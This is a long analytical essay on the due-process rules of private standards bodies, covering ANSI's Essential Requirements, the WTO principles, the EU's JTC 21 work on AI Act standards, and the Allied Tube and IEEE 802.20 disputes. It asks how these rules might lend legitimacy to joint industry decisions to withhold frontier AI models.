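# Procedural Requirements in Private Standards Bodies and Their Use for Decisions to Withhold Frontier AI

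## What private standards bodies do and the rules they follow

A standard is a published technical rule for repeated use. It may set a dimension, a test method, a level of performance or the way to do a job, and it is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a regulator makes it binding. A standards body writes and maintains standards. Most US standards bodies are private, typically professional societies and trade associations, and they cover a wide range of subjects. In the summer of 2026 the Acoustical Society of America (2026) sought comments on a method for testing hearing with pure tones. The American Nuclear Society's *Two ANS standards open for public comment* (2026) lists a draft, open for comment until June, on the risk that an aircraft crash poses to a nuclear facility.

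The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation, oversees much of this work and grants the title "American National Standard" to standards developed through a process it has approved. According to its training slides, *American National Standards (ANS) Process* (2025), ANSI accredits 235 standards bodies, and more than 14,000 standards carry the title.

### How a voluntary text comes to bind

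Private standards become binding most directly through law. A regulator without the staff to write its own technical rules can cite a private standard by number, which gives the standard the force of the regulation. For example, the industrial helmet standard Z89.1 is a voluntary industry text, but the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration names editions of it in its rule on head protection, so an American employer whose workers need helmets can hardly treat it as optional. ISEA's *ANSI is Seeking Public Review of Head Protection Standard Revision* concerns the latest revision of Z89.1.

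Private bodies also draft model building codes. States and cities enact them, often with local changes, and inspectors enforce the enacted versions. The codes cite other standards for wiring, pipe or glass, which also become conditions of a building permit.

Firms can also be pushed to follow a standard without legislation. A purchaser can write the standard into its contracts, and when that purchaser is a government or a very large firm, suppliers tend to follow the standard for all their customers. An insurer can charge more, or refuse cover, for a factory whose equipment does not conform. Market pressure can have the same effect, since a manufacturer may legally make plugs that fit no socket but will struggle to sell them.

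International standards also enter national regulation through trade law. *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) explains that the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges governments to use international standards as a basis for regulation, but leaves them some freedom over which standard to choose and how to use it. A standards committee can therefore shape a country's product rules even if none of that country's experts attended its meetings.

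### Authority from procedure

This gives private committees a power over outsiders that normally calls for some justification. Legislatures are elected and regulators get their authority from statutes, but standards bodies have neither basis for their power. They can cite their members' expertise, but many members work for the companies whose products the standard will govern, and expertise alone does not settle whose interests should give way.

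Standards bodies mostly offer procedural legitimacy, a claim to be obeyed that rests on how a group reached its decision. The claim depends on who could take part, whether anyone answered the objections, how the vote went and what the losing side could do afterwards, not on whether the decision was correct. Someone who thinks a committee chose the wrong guard for a circular saw still has a reason to accept the choice if she had a fair chance to argue against it. Her reason is weaker if she learned of the committee only after the vote, and it almost disappears if the makers of the chosen guard held most of the seats.

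Weiss (2016) takes this reasoning a long way in an article for the standards body ASTM International. He interprets WTO policy to mean that whether a standard is international depends on the process that produced it, not on which organisation published it. ASTM benefits from that interpretation because it is an American organisation that wants its standards to count as international. Even so, the argument shows how much depends on procedure in this field.

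### ANSI's role

ANSI does not write standards. PHTA's *ANSI Essential Requirements*, a page from the American trade association for pools and hot tubs, describes the division of labour: ANSI supplies the structure, standards bodies write the texts, and ANSI's approval confirms that they followed its principles. The structure is a rulebook, the ANSI Essential Requirements, which sets out the due process that a standards body must follow before its text can become an American National Standard. By due process ANSI (2025) means the right of any party with a direct and material interest to express a position, have it considered and appeal. (ANSI's own word for a standards body is "developer", which in writing about AI usually means something else.)

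Three ANSI committees provide oversight. The Executive Standards Council accredits standards bodies, audits them and maintains the rulebook. The Board of Standards Review approves individual standards, and the Appeals Board hears complaints at the final stage. ANSI describes the people on these committees as neutral professionals, but says it draws them from its own membership, which includes standards bodies. Their neutrality therefore depends on ANSI's conflict-of-interest procedures.

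To gain accreditation, an applicant must be a legal entity and must submit written procedures that satisfy the Essential Requirements. ANSI announces the application and invites comments before the Council decides. Government bodies can also be accredited. The Information Technology Laboratory of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has its own accredited procedures, and NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) makes the latest edition of the Essential Requirements the final authority on any question of procedure. A body that stops complying and does not correct the fault after notice loses its accreditation, and all the American National Standards that depended on that accreditation lose their approval.

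ANSI's *ASD Compliance Webinar 2025* (2025) points out that accreditation covers only the procedures a body uses for American National Standards. The same body may publish other standards by any method it likes, so an accredited organisation's name on a document does not show that anyone outside the organisation had a vote. A buyer has to look for the ANSI logo or the words "an American National Standard" on the cover. A few bodies with long and successful records, called Audited Designators, may apply those words to their own standards without going to ANSI's Board of Standards Review, in return for additional audits.

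The edition in force dates from January 2025. On 13 February 2026, ANSI (2026) told accredited bodies that it "remains in effect without change" and gave them until 9 March to confirm their compliance with it. ANSI's website still carried that edition in late July 2026.

### One standard from proposal to publication

The ANSI-accredited standards committee O1, for example, maintains O1.1, a safety standard for industrial and commercial woodworking machines. The committee opened the standard for public comment from 24 July to 7 September 2026, according to Woodshop News' *Public Comment Period Open for Industry Safety Standards* (2026). The comment period falls roughly in the middle of the process.

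A standards body begins a project by filing a form that notifies ANSI that it intends to write or revise a standard. The notice appears in ANSI's weekly bulletin, *Standards Action*, which also carries draft standards open for comment, meeting announcements and committee openings, according to PHCPPros' *ANSI Releases 2026 Standards Action Publishing Calendar*. Outsiders have 30 days to comment on whether the project should exist. A commenter who asserts in writing that the proposal duplicates or conflicts with another American National Standard can oblige the standards body to hold a meeting. The meeting normally takes place within 90 days and before any draft goes out for public review, and its outcome is not binding.

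The standards body also has to assemble a consensus body, the group whose recorded vote shows whether a standard has enough agreement. Consensus here means substantial agreement after the group has considered objections, which is more than a bare majority but less than unanimity. Under ANSI's rules, the standards body sorts members with a similar stake into interest categories, such as producers and users. For a safety standard like O1.1, the customary limit for any one category is one-third of the membership, so the machine makers could not carry a vote without votes from other categories.

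ANSI places few limits on how a standard is drafted. A working group may start from an existing document, and ANSI's rules on participation apply only to the consensus body unless the standards body extends them to its subgroups. The rules are stricter once a draft is out for comment, which may happen while the consensus body is already voting. The committee must try to resolve each objection and write to the objector with the result and the reasons. Unresolved objections go to the consensus body, whose members may then change their votes. If the committee changes a requirement, even from "should" to "shall", it must send the change out for comment again. ANSI's example of an acceptable voting rule requires more than half the consensus body to vote and two-thirds of those voting to be in favour.

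The standards body must resolve any procedural appeal (a complaint that the committee broke its rules) before the file goes to ANSI. The file is due within a year of the close of comments, or by early September 2027 for O1.1, unless the committee gives good cause for a different schedule. A standard with no recorded objections can pass administratively. If objections remain, the Board of Standards Review examines whether the committee followed its accredited procedures, reached consensus and tried to satisfy the objectors.

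This review mostly concerns process, but the Board must also refuse a standard that it finds contrary to the public interest, unfair or unsuitable for national use. These broad grounds are somewhat inconsistent with the idea that ANSI judges only how a standard was developed. A sound procedure is necessary for approval and usually sufficient, but it does not guarantee it.

After approval, the standards body has six months to publish the standard. Under the ordinary maintenance schedule, it must then revise, reaffirm or withdraw the standard within five years, subject to extensions. A standard that has been neither revised nor reaffirmed loses its status after ten years. In some circumstances, ANSI also lets a consensus body adopt a provisional standard on a ballot of as little as two weeks, with no right of appeal beforehand. The provisional standard lasts two years at most, and the full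 process must start within 45 days of its approval.

### The WTO decision of 2000 and the two codes compared

The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade required governments to use international standards but did not list the organisations whose standards qualified. In 2000, the committee of member governments that runs the agreement adopted a decision setting out six principles for developing such standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and a "development dimension" that concerns poorer countries (reprinted in WTO 2017). The principles also apply to technical work that an international body delegates to someone else.

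ANSI's list has ten items. The table pairs each with its nearest counterpart among the six.

| ANSI requirement | Nearest WTO principle | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Openness | ANSI admits any party with a direct and material interest, individuals included; the WTO principle concerns membership for relevant bodies from all WTO countries |
| Lack of dominance | Impartiality and consensus | ANSI guards against any one category, individual or organisation; the WTO against favour to particular suppliers, countries or regions |
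| Balance | None | ANSI has numerical ceilings for interest categories |
| Coordination and harmonization | Coherence | ANSI covers conflicts among American National Standards; the WTO covers overlap between international bodies |
| Notification | Transparency | Both require early notice; the WTO text adds a periodic work programme |
| Consideration of views and objections | Transparency; impartiality and consensus | ANSI requires a written answer with reasons to each objector |
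| Consensus vote | Impartiality and consensus | ANSI requires evidence that includes a vote; the WTO text has no vote count |
| Appeals | None | ANSI requires an impartial hearing for procedural complaints |
| Written procedures | Transparency, in part | ANSI covers the whole process; the WTO text covers information and comment |
| Compliance with ANSI's policies | None | Covers patents, commercial terms, competition law and records |
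| None | Effectiveness and relevance | The WTO text addresses content: standards should meet market needs and avoid stifling innovation |
| None | Development dimension | The WTO text calls for practical help so that developing countries can take part |

The most important requirements missing from the WTO principles are balance and appeals. Both are missing because the WTO committee focused on representation by country, whereas ANSI focuses on representation by interest group. A process open to every country can satisfy the WTO principles even if every delegation consists of manufacturers, and a consensus body can satisfy ANSI's limits on each interest group's share of members without having any foreign members. The WTO decision calls for procedures that try to reconcile conflicting arguments, but it gives delegations no one to complain to when those procedures fail.

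The WTO's development dimension has no real equivalent in the ANSI text. ANSI forbids "undue financial barriers to participation", which helps small firms and consumer groups. The WTO principle goes further and recommends technical assistance, on the ground that a process formally open to poor countries can still exclude them in practice. ANSI comes closer to the WTO principle of coherence. It requires good-faith efforts to resolve conflicts between American National Standards and will not approve a duplicate without a compelling need, but it has no general duty for standards bodies to avoid duplicating the work of their counterparts abroad.

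The codes also differ in force. ANSI's rules use "shall", and ANSI can withdraw accreditation, whereas the WTO principles use "should" and no office accredits bodies under them. ANSI has taken some care to keep its rules compatible with the trade system. The comment period for O1.1 lasted 45 days, but a related WTO code lets an interested party in any member country ask for at least 60 days in total. ANSI notes that its provisions together satisfy that rule.

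### Withholding decisions

A withholding decision is a decision not to release an AI model or capability, or to release it only to selected users. The decisions discussed here concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. An AI developer, meaning a company that trains and releases AI models, needs no special authority to withhold its own product, just as a drug company needs none to shelve a compound. A joint decision is harder to defend because several competitors would be agreeing on what none of them will sell. Their agreement would affect customers, smaller rivals and researchers who had no part in it, as well as the public, which bears the risk if the group releases something it should have held back. The companies would be unelected and would employ much of the relevant expertise themselves, roughly like the makers of woodworking machines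 who help write the rules for saws. However, a standard is a rule for repeated use, and ANSI keeps primarily commercial terms out of its standards, while a decision about one model is a single act with large commercial effects, perhaps taken in days and on evidence that the group cannot publish. In both cases, an outsider who disagrees with the result can still ask why the group's agreement should bind anyone else.

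## Notice and openness: who may take part and who does

The ANSI and WTO codes require standards bodies to announce their work early enough for outsiders to respond, and to admit people who have a stake in it. A standards body can usually document that it did both, but it is harder to establish whether the people affected took part. The European committee that writes standards for the EU's AI law has been in a dispute over that question since early 2025.

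### ANSI's notice steps

The form announcing a project must explain why the standard is needed and identify the groups it will probably affect directly. If the list of groups changes substantively, the standards body must file again. During the 30-day comment period, anyone with a direct and material interest may also ask for more information or a discussion, and ANSI requires a written answer within 30 days of the comment deadline. A standards body doesn't have to file the form to reaffirm or withdraw a standard, or to revise one under "continuous maintenance", where it accepts proposals for change at any time and advertises that it does.

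| Step | Time allowed | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Project announcement | 30 days for comment | New standards and most revisions |
| Deliberation | Within 90 days of the comment deadline | A commenter asserts duplication or conflict in writing |
| Public review | At least 30 days | *Standards Action* prints the full text of the changes |
| Public review | At least 45 days | Readers can get an electronic copy within a day of asking |
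| Public review | At least 60 days | Neither of those arrangements is available |

In the deliberation, the standards body, the commenter and representatives of the groups concerned meet to discuss whether there is a compelling need for the project. Under ANSI's narrow definition, two standards conflict if complying with one, on terms it permits, would prevent someone from complying properly with the other. Within 30 days of the meeting, the standards body must send a written report to the commenter and to ANSI, and other participants may file their own. The meeting is not binding, but ANSI's Board of Standards Review can read all the reports if the standard later comes up for approval. A commenter cannot stall a project by refusing every date, because ANSI excuses a standards body that tried in good faith to hold the meeting and failed.

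Public review is longer when the text is harder to obtain. A contested project could spend 30 days in comment, 90 days waiting for deliberation and 60 days in public review. That is about six months, excluding drafting, which may be far too long for a decision to withhold frontier AI.

The rules also limit the effect of late or unrelated comments. If a comment arrives after the review has closed, the standards body may consider it immediately or hold it over as a proposal for the next edition. It also holds over timely comments that are unrelated to the change under review.

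ANSI's notice rules also cover the identity of the people who vote. Any interested party may ask for the name, affiliation and interest category of each member of the consensus body. If a member serves as an individual, the party may also ask for the names of any sponsors who fund that member's participation. A joint body of AI developers could easily adopt this rule, because a list of the people who decided to withhold a model, and of who pays them, would reveal very little about the dangerous capability.

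### The WTO's rules

Under the transparency principle in the WTO decision of 2000, international standards bodies should give interested parties in all WTO member countries easy access to essential information about current work, drafts and results. At a minimum, a body should publish an early notice, supply draft texts on request, allow adequate time for written comments and take those comments into account. The principle does not specify a number of days. Under the openness principle, membership should be open without discrimination to the relevant bodies of all WTO members, at every stage from proposing new work to voting. This requirement became important in the WTO's tuna dispute.

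The 60-day rule comes from a different text, the Code of Good Practice annexed to the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade. It covers national and regional standards bodies, including private ones. In the legal commentary *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, Du counts 192 bodies from 154 countries and territories that accepted the code between 1995 and 2021, including ANSI. A body that accepts the code must publish a work programme at least every six months and allow at least 60 days for comments before it adopts a standard. It must also send the draft to any interested party in a WTO member country who asks for it.

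The code lets a body shorten the 60 days "where urgent problems of safety, health or environment arise or threaten to arise". It sets no shorter minimum and doesn't require the body to get anyone's permission. A model that could help someone attack a power grid would fit the wording, though the code governs standards, not single decisions about products. With so few limits on the exception, preventing misuse depends on someone being able to challenge its use, and the code offers little help with that. It asks a standards body to give "sympathetic consideration" to representations from other bodies that have accepted the code and to make an objective effort to resolve complaints. According to Du, no WTO panel or appeal report has directly interpreted the code.

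### Who counts as interested

ANSI bans undue financial barriers and also forbids standards bodies to require membership of any organisation for a vote on the consensus body. Without this rule, the many standards bodies that are membership societies could sell votes along with their subscriptions. Standards bodies also may not unreasonably restrict votes on the basis of technical qualifications "or other such requirements".

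ANSI's ban on undue barriers permits some charges, but ANSI does not specify how high they may be. Its ban on unreasonable restrictions would probably let a committee on reactor safety require its members to understand reactors. A joint body that handled secret evidence about AI models might want its members to hold security clearances. Under ANSI's rule, it would have to show that this requirement was reasonable, and whoever grants the clearances would gain a say over who votes.

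The test of direct and material interest excludes people who have an opinion but nothing at stake. On a natural reading, it admits a furniture factory that would have to replace its saws, and probably the factory's insurer, but not a retired engineer who cares about saws. The test is harder to apply when many people each have a small or uncertain stake. ANSI's suggested interest categories include consumers, labour and the "directly affected public", so the rules do not exclude them. But the standards body makes the first decision about whose interest is direct, and anyone who appeals must prove that the committee's action has harmed or will harm them.

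This test is meant to admit everyone with a stake, but applied to a withholding decision it would more readily admit those with reasons to favour release than those with reasons to fear it. Customers who wanted the model, and smaller firms that had planned to build on it, could identify themselves at once and estimate their losses. Most of the people the decision protects could not, because nobody knows in advance whose hospital or bank an attacker would choose. They would need an appointed representative, as consumers and workers have in the EU's standards committees.

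### How formal openness fails

Participation costs money even when a committee charges nothing. Work on a standard can take years of meetings, and an organisation has to pay someone to read the drafts, travel and argue. Unlike a manufacturer, a consumer group has no sales that depend on the standard to offset this expense. A small organisation could also follow only a small fraction of the work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) refers to a data set of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects.

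The EU deals with this by funding four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers, known as Annex III organisations after the part of the EU's standardisation regulation that covers them. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that their average annual grants for standards work were €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation. That comes to about €4.2 million a year across all the products and services that European standards cover. The Commission's evaluation found that EU money offsets most of these organisations' costs. They still have difficulty with the length of the procedures, the cost of attending, the way standards bodies are run and a shortage of people with the right skills.

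Participants need timely information as well as money. For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), a book about the private bodies that write international accounting and product standards, Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed businesses in several countries and industries about their part in this work. They found that influence depended less on a country's economic power than on whether its domestic standards bodies passed on information in time and presented a single position abroad. Europe does well by this measure because each country typically has one national body that feeds into the international ones. The United States, with its 235 accredited bodies, often does not. A large American firm can therefore learn of an international draft only after its European competitors have shaped it, even though the formal rules treat both alike.

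Büthe and Mattli surveyed only companies, so their results cannot show how consumer groups or unions fare. Organisations with fewer staff seem unlikely to hear about drafts sooner than companies do.

A notice can also satisfy the rules but come too late to be of much use. Public review can run at the same time as the final ballot, so an outsider may first see a text while the members are voting on it. Members who sat in the working group had months to influence the first draft, but she has to persuade people to reverse a position, which is harder.

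### Paid texts and the ruling of 2024

Many standards bodies fund themselves partly by selling their standards. The WTO code allows this if foreign and domestic buyers pay the same fee, apart from the real cost of delivery. CEN and CENELEC, the private bodies that write most European standards, sell theirs through their national members. Selling standards is awkward when a standard has legal effect, because citizens may have to pay to find out what the law requires.

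European law raises this problem through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to fill in the technical detail of EU legislation. If the Commission approves a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity" with the part of the law that the standard covers, meaning that authorities presume it complies. Following the standard is formally voluntary, but a company that chooses another route has to prove compliance without that presumption.

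In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice of the EU treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know later relied on that status when they asked the Commission for copies of the standards and challenged its refusal in court. On 5 March 2024 the Court ruled for them (Case C-588/21 P). EU rules on public access let the Commission refuse a document to protect commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Court found such an interest, based on the rule of law and the principle that people must have free access to the law.

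The European Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but only once they are published in the *Official Journal*. It argues that before publication a draft has no legal effects and the ruling does not apply. It takes the same view of minutes, agendas and experts' contributions, and concludes that it must refuse to disclose them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

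This reading of the judgment is plausible because the Court's reasoning rested on the legal effects of finished standards. However, it does little to change participation. Readers can get the finished text free of charge, but during drafting, when their comments could still change it, they can see only what the standards body chooses to release.

### The European committee on AI standards

CEN and CENELEC set up their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write standards on AI. In 2023, before the EU had adopted its AI Act, the European Commission asked them for standards to support it. A revised request in 2025 covers the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately, according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025), so JTC 21 has no say over the release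 of a frontier model. Its work is still a detailed example of a private committee writing AI rules with legal effect under severe time pressure.

National standards bodies appoint the committee's experts. All four Annex III organisations follow its work. Small Business Standards chairs the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, which the committee created in January 2023 after the confederation and Small Business Standards proposed it. ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS seems only to monitor. Other civil society groups, including 5Rights and Algorithm Audit, are also active. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They advise on the law but do not draft or vote.

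The European Commission holds no official figures on how many of the experts work for industry. It points to a questionnaire that the inclusiveness task group launched in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, says that a few large companies dominate the work and that the biggest technology firms have too many seats.

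Both claims could be true. The majority in the questionnaire includes "independents", who may be consultants with industrial clients. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to declare whom they represent for this reason. A head count also does not show who writes the drafts. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim because the results are on the standards bodies' online platform, where JTC 21's folders require a personal login.

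In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory used the EU's access rules to ask the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission replied in late August that it did not hold them. Even officials with a login can see only which national body appointed each expert. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use meeting information that is not in the official minutes. An ANSI-accredited body would have to give an interested party the affiliations of its voting members on request.

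The Commission defends industry's presence by saying that the work needs highly technical people and that companies are the main users of the standards. Those are good reasons to have industry experts on the committee, but they do not explain why the public should not know who employs them.

### Delay and the accelerated procedure

The committee missed the deadline of 30 April 2025 set in the Commission's first request. When officials reviewed all the drafts that February, they found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, scope and structure, and with how they fitted together. The committee could not always adopt an existing international text. The Commission had already rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, as a way to meet the Act's rule on quality management because it rested on a different idea of risk.

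At a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two main changes. A small drafting group, chosen from experts already active in the committee, would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". Each draft would still go to public enquiry, the European equivalent of ANSI's public review, but a draft that got a positive result could skip the formal vote, normally the last ballot of the national members.

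Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. CEN-CENELEC replied in effect that the process was still open, since all national members and stakeholders could take part in the enquiry, and that it had consulted the Annex III organisations first.

The defence is weaker than it looks because, where a draft skips the formal vote, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, on which it starts work immediately after publication. A critic can therefore report a serious fault on time, and the faulty text can still become the published standard. Under ANSI's rules, the committee would have to try to resolve the objection and show it to the voting members before approval. The change also weakens the Commission's argument to the Ombudsman that any stakeholder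 can review and comment on the drafts at the enquiry stage.

Some acceleration was hard to avoid because the rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and companies would have had to comply without any standards to follow. In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the lack of finished standards and guidance had made the original date unrealistic for many businesses. A private committee's delay thus helped to postpone legal requirements, even though no legislature had given the committee any power over the timetable.

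The Act allows the Commission to write the rules itself, as "common specifications", if the standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage and might publish guidance instead. It preferred to wait for a text that industry and other interested groups supported.

Outsiders had trouble following this work. The creator of a public website that tracks the standards described the problem on the AI Standards Hub, a British information service. Until the first drafts came out for comment, he wrote, people who wanted a clear picture needed access to committee meetings or had to piece it together from fragments of minutes and draft work programmes.

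The first result was EN 18286, a standard for the quality management systems that providers of high-risk AI must operate. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). Its public enquiry had not yet opened on 23 October 2025, so the stages from enquiry to adoption took less than nine months. By early December 2026, more than five years after the committee's creation, the Commission had published the standard's reference in the *Official Journal*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies this as the first reference published for any standard under the AI Act.

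At almost the same time, on 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, responded to the complaint about secrecy by asking the Commission to improve transparency in the development of the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission interprets the 2024 ruling to mean that EN 18286 is now part of EU law and anyone may ask to read it, but that the minutes of the meetings that produced it are still not available to the public.

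## Balance and dominance: limits on any one interest

One industry can fill a committee even when participation is open. A manufacturer with a large travel budget can meet every entry condition and send twenty people. ANSI therefore has separate rules on balance and dominance. Balance concerns the share of seats each interest category holds, which anyone can check from a list of members and their categories. Dominance concerns influence, which is much harder to observe.

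### ANSI's ceilings and the dominance test

ANSI limits any one interest category to one-third of the members of a consensus body that deals with safety-related standards. On other consensus bodies, no category should have a majority.

ANSI's balance rule is weaker than a fixed ceiling on each interest category. ANSI describes the numerical ceilings as the criteria used "historically" and says only that the process "should" have a balance of interests. A standards body can ask ANSI's Executive Standards Council to approve a different formula. If it has no approved alternative and its consensus body is out of balance, it must seek members from the underrepresented categories, but it does not have to find any. A committee of manufacturers that advertises for consumer members and gets no replies has therefore probably complied.

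Standards bodies differ in how firmly their procedures limit any one interest. The AARST Consortium on National Standards' *Standards Development Policies and Procedures* (2026), which governs standards on radon in buildings, keeps ANSI's "should" for the one-third limit. EIMA, the trade association for exterior insulation systems, allows a larger share but words its limit more firmly. Under its *Standards Development Procedures* (2026), no single group "may" make up more than half of the list of people EIMA asks to vote.

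ANSI's ban on dominance uses the word "shall", so it is mandatory. It covers dominant authority, leadership or influence that comes from "superior leverage, strength, or representation" and that excludes fair consideration of other viewpoints. A company can therefore have great influence without breaking the rule if other viewpoints get fair consideration. Because leverage and strength count as well as representation, even a company with very few seats can break the rule.

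A standards body has to test for dominance only if someone with a direct and material interest claims in writing that it occurred. This spares hundreds of committees a routine investigation that would mostly find nothing, but it leaves enforcement to the people who lost, who may not know why. For example, a user outvoted by eight consultants can't complain that one company paid them all unless she finds out that it did.

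### How the categories decide the result

A standards body must consider at least three categories: producers, users and general interest. It can add others, such as distributors, insurers or testing laboratories. The general interest category is only for people whose interests no other category covers. A standards body may not create categories to avoid the balance requirements.

ANSI's rules typically classify members by the business of their employer or of the sponsor they represent. For example, if a saw maker pays a consultant to represent it on a committee, the consultant counts as a producer. Members must also disclose funding from the standards body or anyone else, in case it affects their classification.

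These rules catch a producer who attends under another name, but not a member whose employer depends on producers for its ordinary business. Suppose a 24-seat committee writes a safety standard for saws. Eight members work for the makers, eight for dealers who sell the makers' saws, and eight for laboratories that earn their fees by testing saws for the makers. Each category has one-third of the seats, so the committee counts as balanced. Yet if the makers wanted a weak guard, every other member would have a financial reason not to oppose them.

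| How the standards body draws the categories | Largest category | One-third test |
|---|---|---|
| Makers, dealers and laboratories separately | 8 of 24 (33%) | Passes |
| Makers and dealers together, laboratories separately | 16 of 24 (67%) | Fails |
| Everyone whose income depends on the makers together | 24 of 24 (100%) | Fails |

Whether these 24 people count as a balanced committee depends on who defines the interest categories. ANSI requires standards bodies to seek user views actively, so it could object that this committee has no users. But ANSI reserves no seats for users, and adding some would not necessarily help. If eight furniture factories replaced the laboratories, the makers and dealers would still have 16 votes, the two-thirds that ANSI's example of a voting rule requires. They could adopt the standard even if every factory objected.

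The ban on categories designed to avoid balance doesn't help much here either. ANSI's own list of possible categories includes both dealers and laboratories, which are different businesses, so a critic would have to show that the standards body separated them for an improper purpose. Checking where each member's employer gets its income would be more useful. An AI standards body would need to check this too if AI developers were the main customers of the firms that evaluate their models.

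### Allied Tube: a packed meeting

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerns the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body that then had more than 31,500 members. The NFPA publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt with little or no change. The Code permitted steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. Indian Head made plastic conduit and wanted the 1981 edition to permit it too.

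Plastic conduit was cheaper to install, but the concern that it might burn and give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire had some scientific basis. The NFPA's expert panel took this concern seriously. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*, the panel first rejected a proposal to allow the conduit, then approved it in December 1979 after further fact-finding and field demonstrations. The proposal then went to a final vote at the 1980 annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present could adopt or reject it.

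Allied Tube, the largest US producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to pack the meeting with new NFPA members who would vote against plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people. Allied recruited 155 of them, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The group spent over $100,000 on membership, registration and attendance. At the meeting, its leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

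The NFPA's board denied Indian Head's appeal, finding that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not violated them. Indian Head then sued under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. The jury also found that Allied had broken no NFPA rule, and that it had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. But the jury still found that Allied had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade, and awarded Indian Head $3.8 million for lost profits, which antitrust law triples.

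Allied relied on a doctrine named after the 1961 *Noerr* case, which lets companies lobby a government for anticompetitive laws without antitrust liability. It argued that the Code was close enough to law for the doctrine to cover lobbying the NFPA. The trial judge agreed and set the verdict aside, but the appeals court reversed him, and the Supreme Court affirmed the reversal by seven votes to two. It held that a company gets no such immunity if it has an economic interest in a product standard and exercises decision-making authority over it in a private association of market participants. Obeying the association's rules did not by itself make Allied's conduct lawful, because those rules might not stop members with a commercial interest from biasing the result.

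The Court decided only the immunity question and declined to set out general rules of liability for standards bodies. But it observed that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make, distribute or buy certain products. Competitors who jointly withhold an AI model make such an agreement explicitly.

ANSI's ceilings might not have prevented what happened. If all 230 recruits voted, they cast 29% of the 784 votes, below even the one-third limit, although other steel employees may already have been members. Without the recruits' votes, the proposal would have passed by 390 to 164. Even a fifth or a quarter of the votes can easily decide a close contest if cast the same way. The case also shows that balance has to hold at the last vote, because the expert panel had already studied the fire risk and changed its mind when its decision was overturned by people who mostly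 lacked the documents to follow the discussion. The NFPA approved plastic conduit for buildings under three storeys in the 1984 Code and for all buildings in the 1987 Code.

### IEEE 802.20: undisclosed sponsors

In Allied Tube, anyone could find out who employed the recruits. The problem was less visible in the 802.20 working group at the IEEE, a professional society for engineers. The group was writing a standard for mobile broadband that would work in vehicles travelling at up to 250 km/h. Members took part as individuals and earned their votes by attending meetings. Qualcomm supported the project, while Intel and Motorola had a large stake in WiMAX, a competing technology.

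In January 2006, an Intel engineer complained that at least 20 consultants in the IEEE 802.20 group were improperly voting as a bloc in Qualcomm's favour, IT World Canada reported. The group's chair later disclosed that he was a Qualcomm consultant. On 5 May, the IEEE's standards association warned members in a memo that disclosures of "true affiliations" had been materially incomplete and that the group had become dominated. *Update on IEEE 802.20* (2006), by Steve Mills, chair of the IEEE's Standards Board, reproduces the memo. The board suspended the whole group on 8 June.

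Mills (2006), in *Status of 802.20*, gave two main reasons: the group had become unusually contentious, with three appeals pending, and a preliminary investigation had found a lack of transparency, possible dominance and other irregularities. One set of appellants had already won in part. IEEE 802's *Appeal Panel Decision in Mollenauer Oprescu Wieczorek vs 802.20* (2006) found that the chair had handled a modified document in a way inconsistent with open and transparent work. Members had not had the document for the required four hours of meeting time before a motion to approve it.

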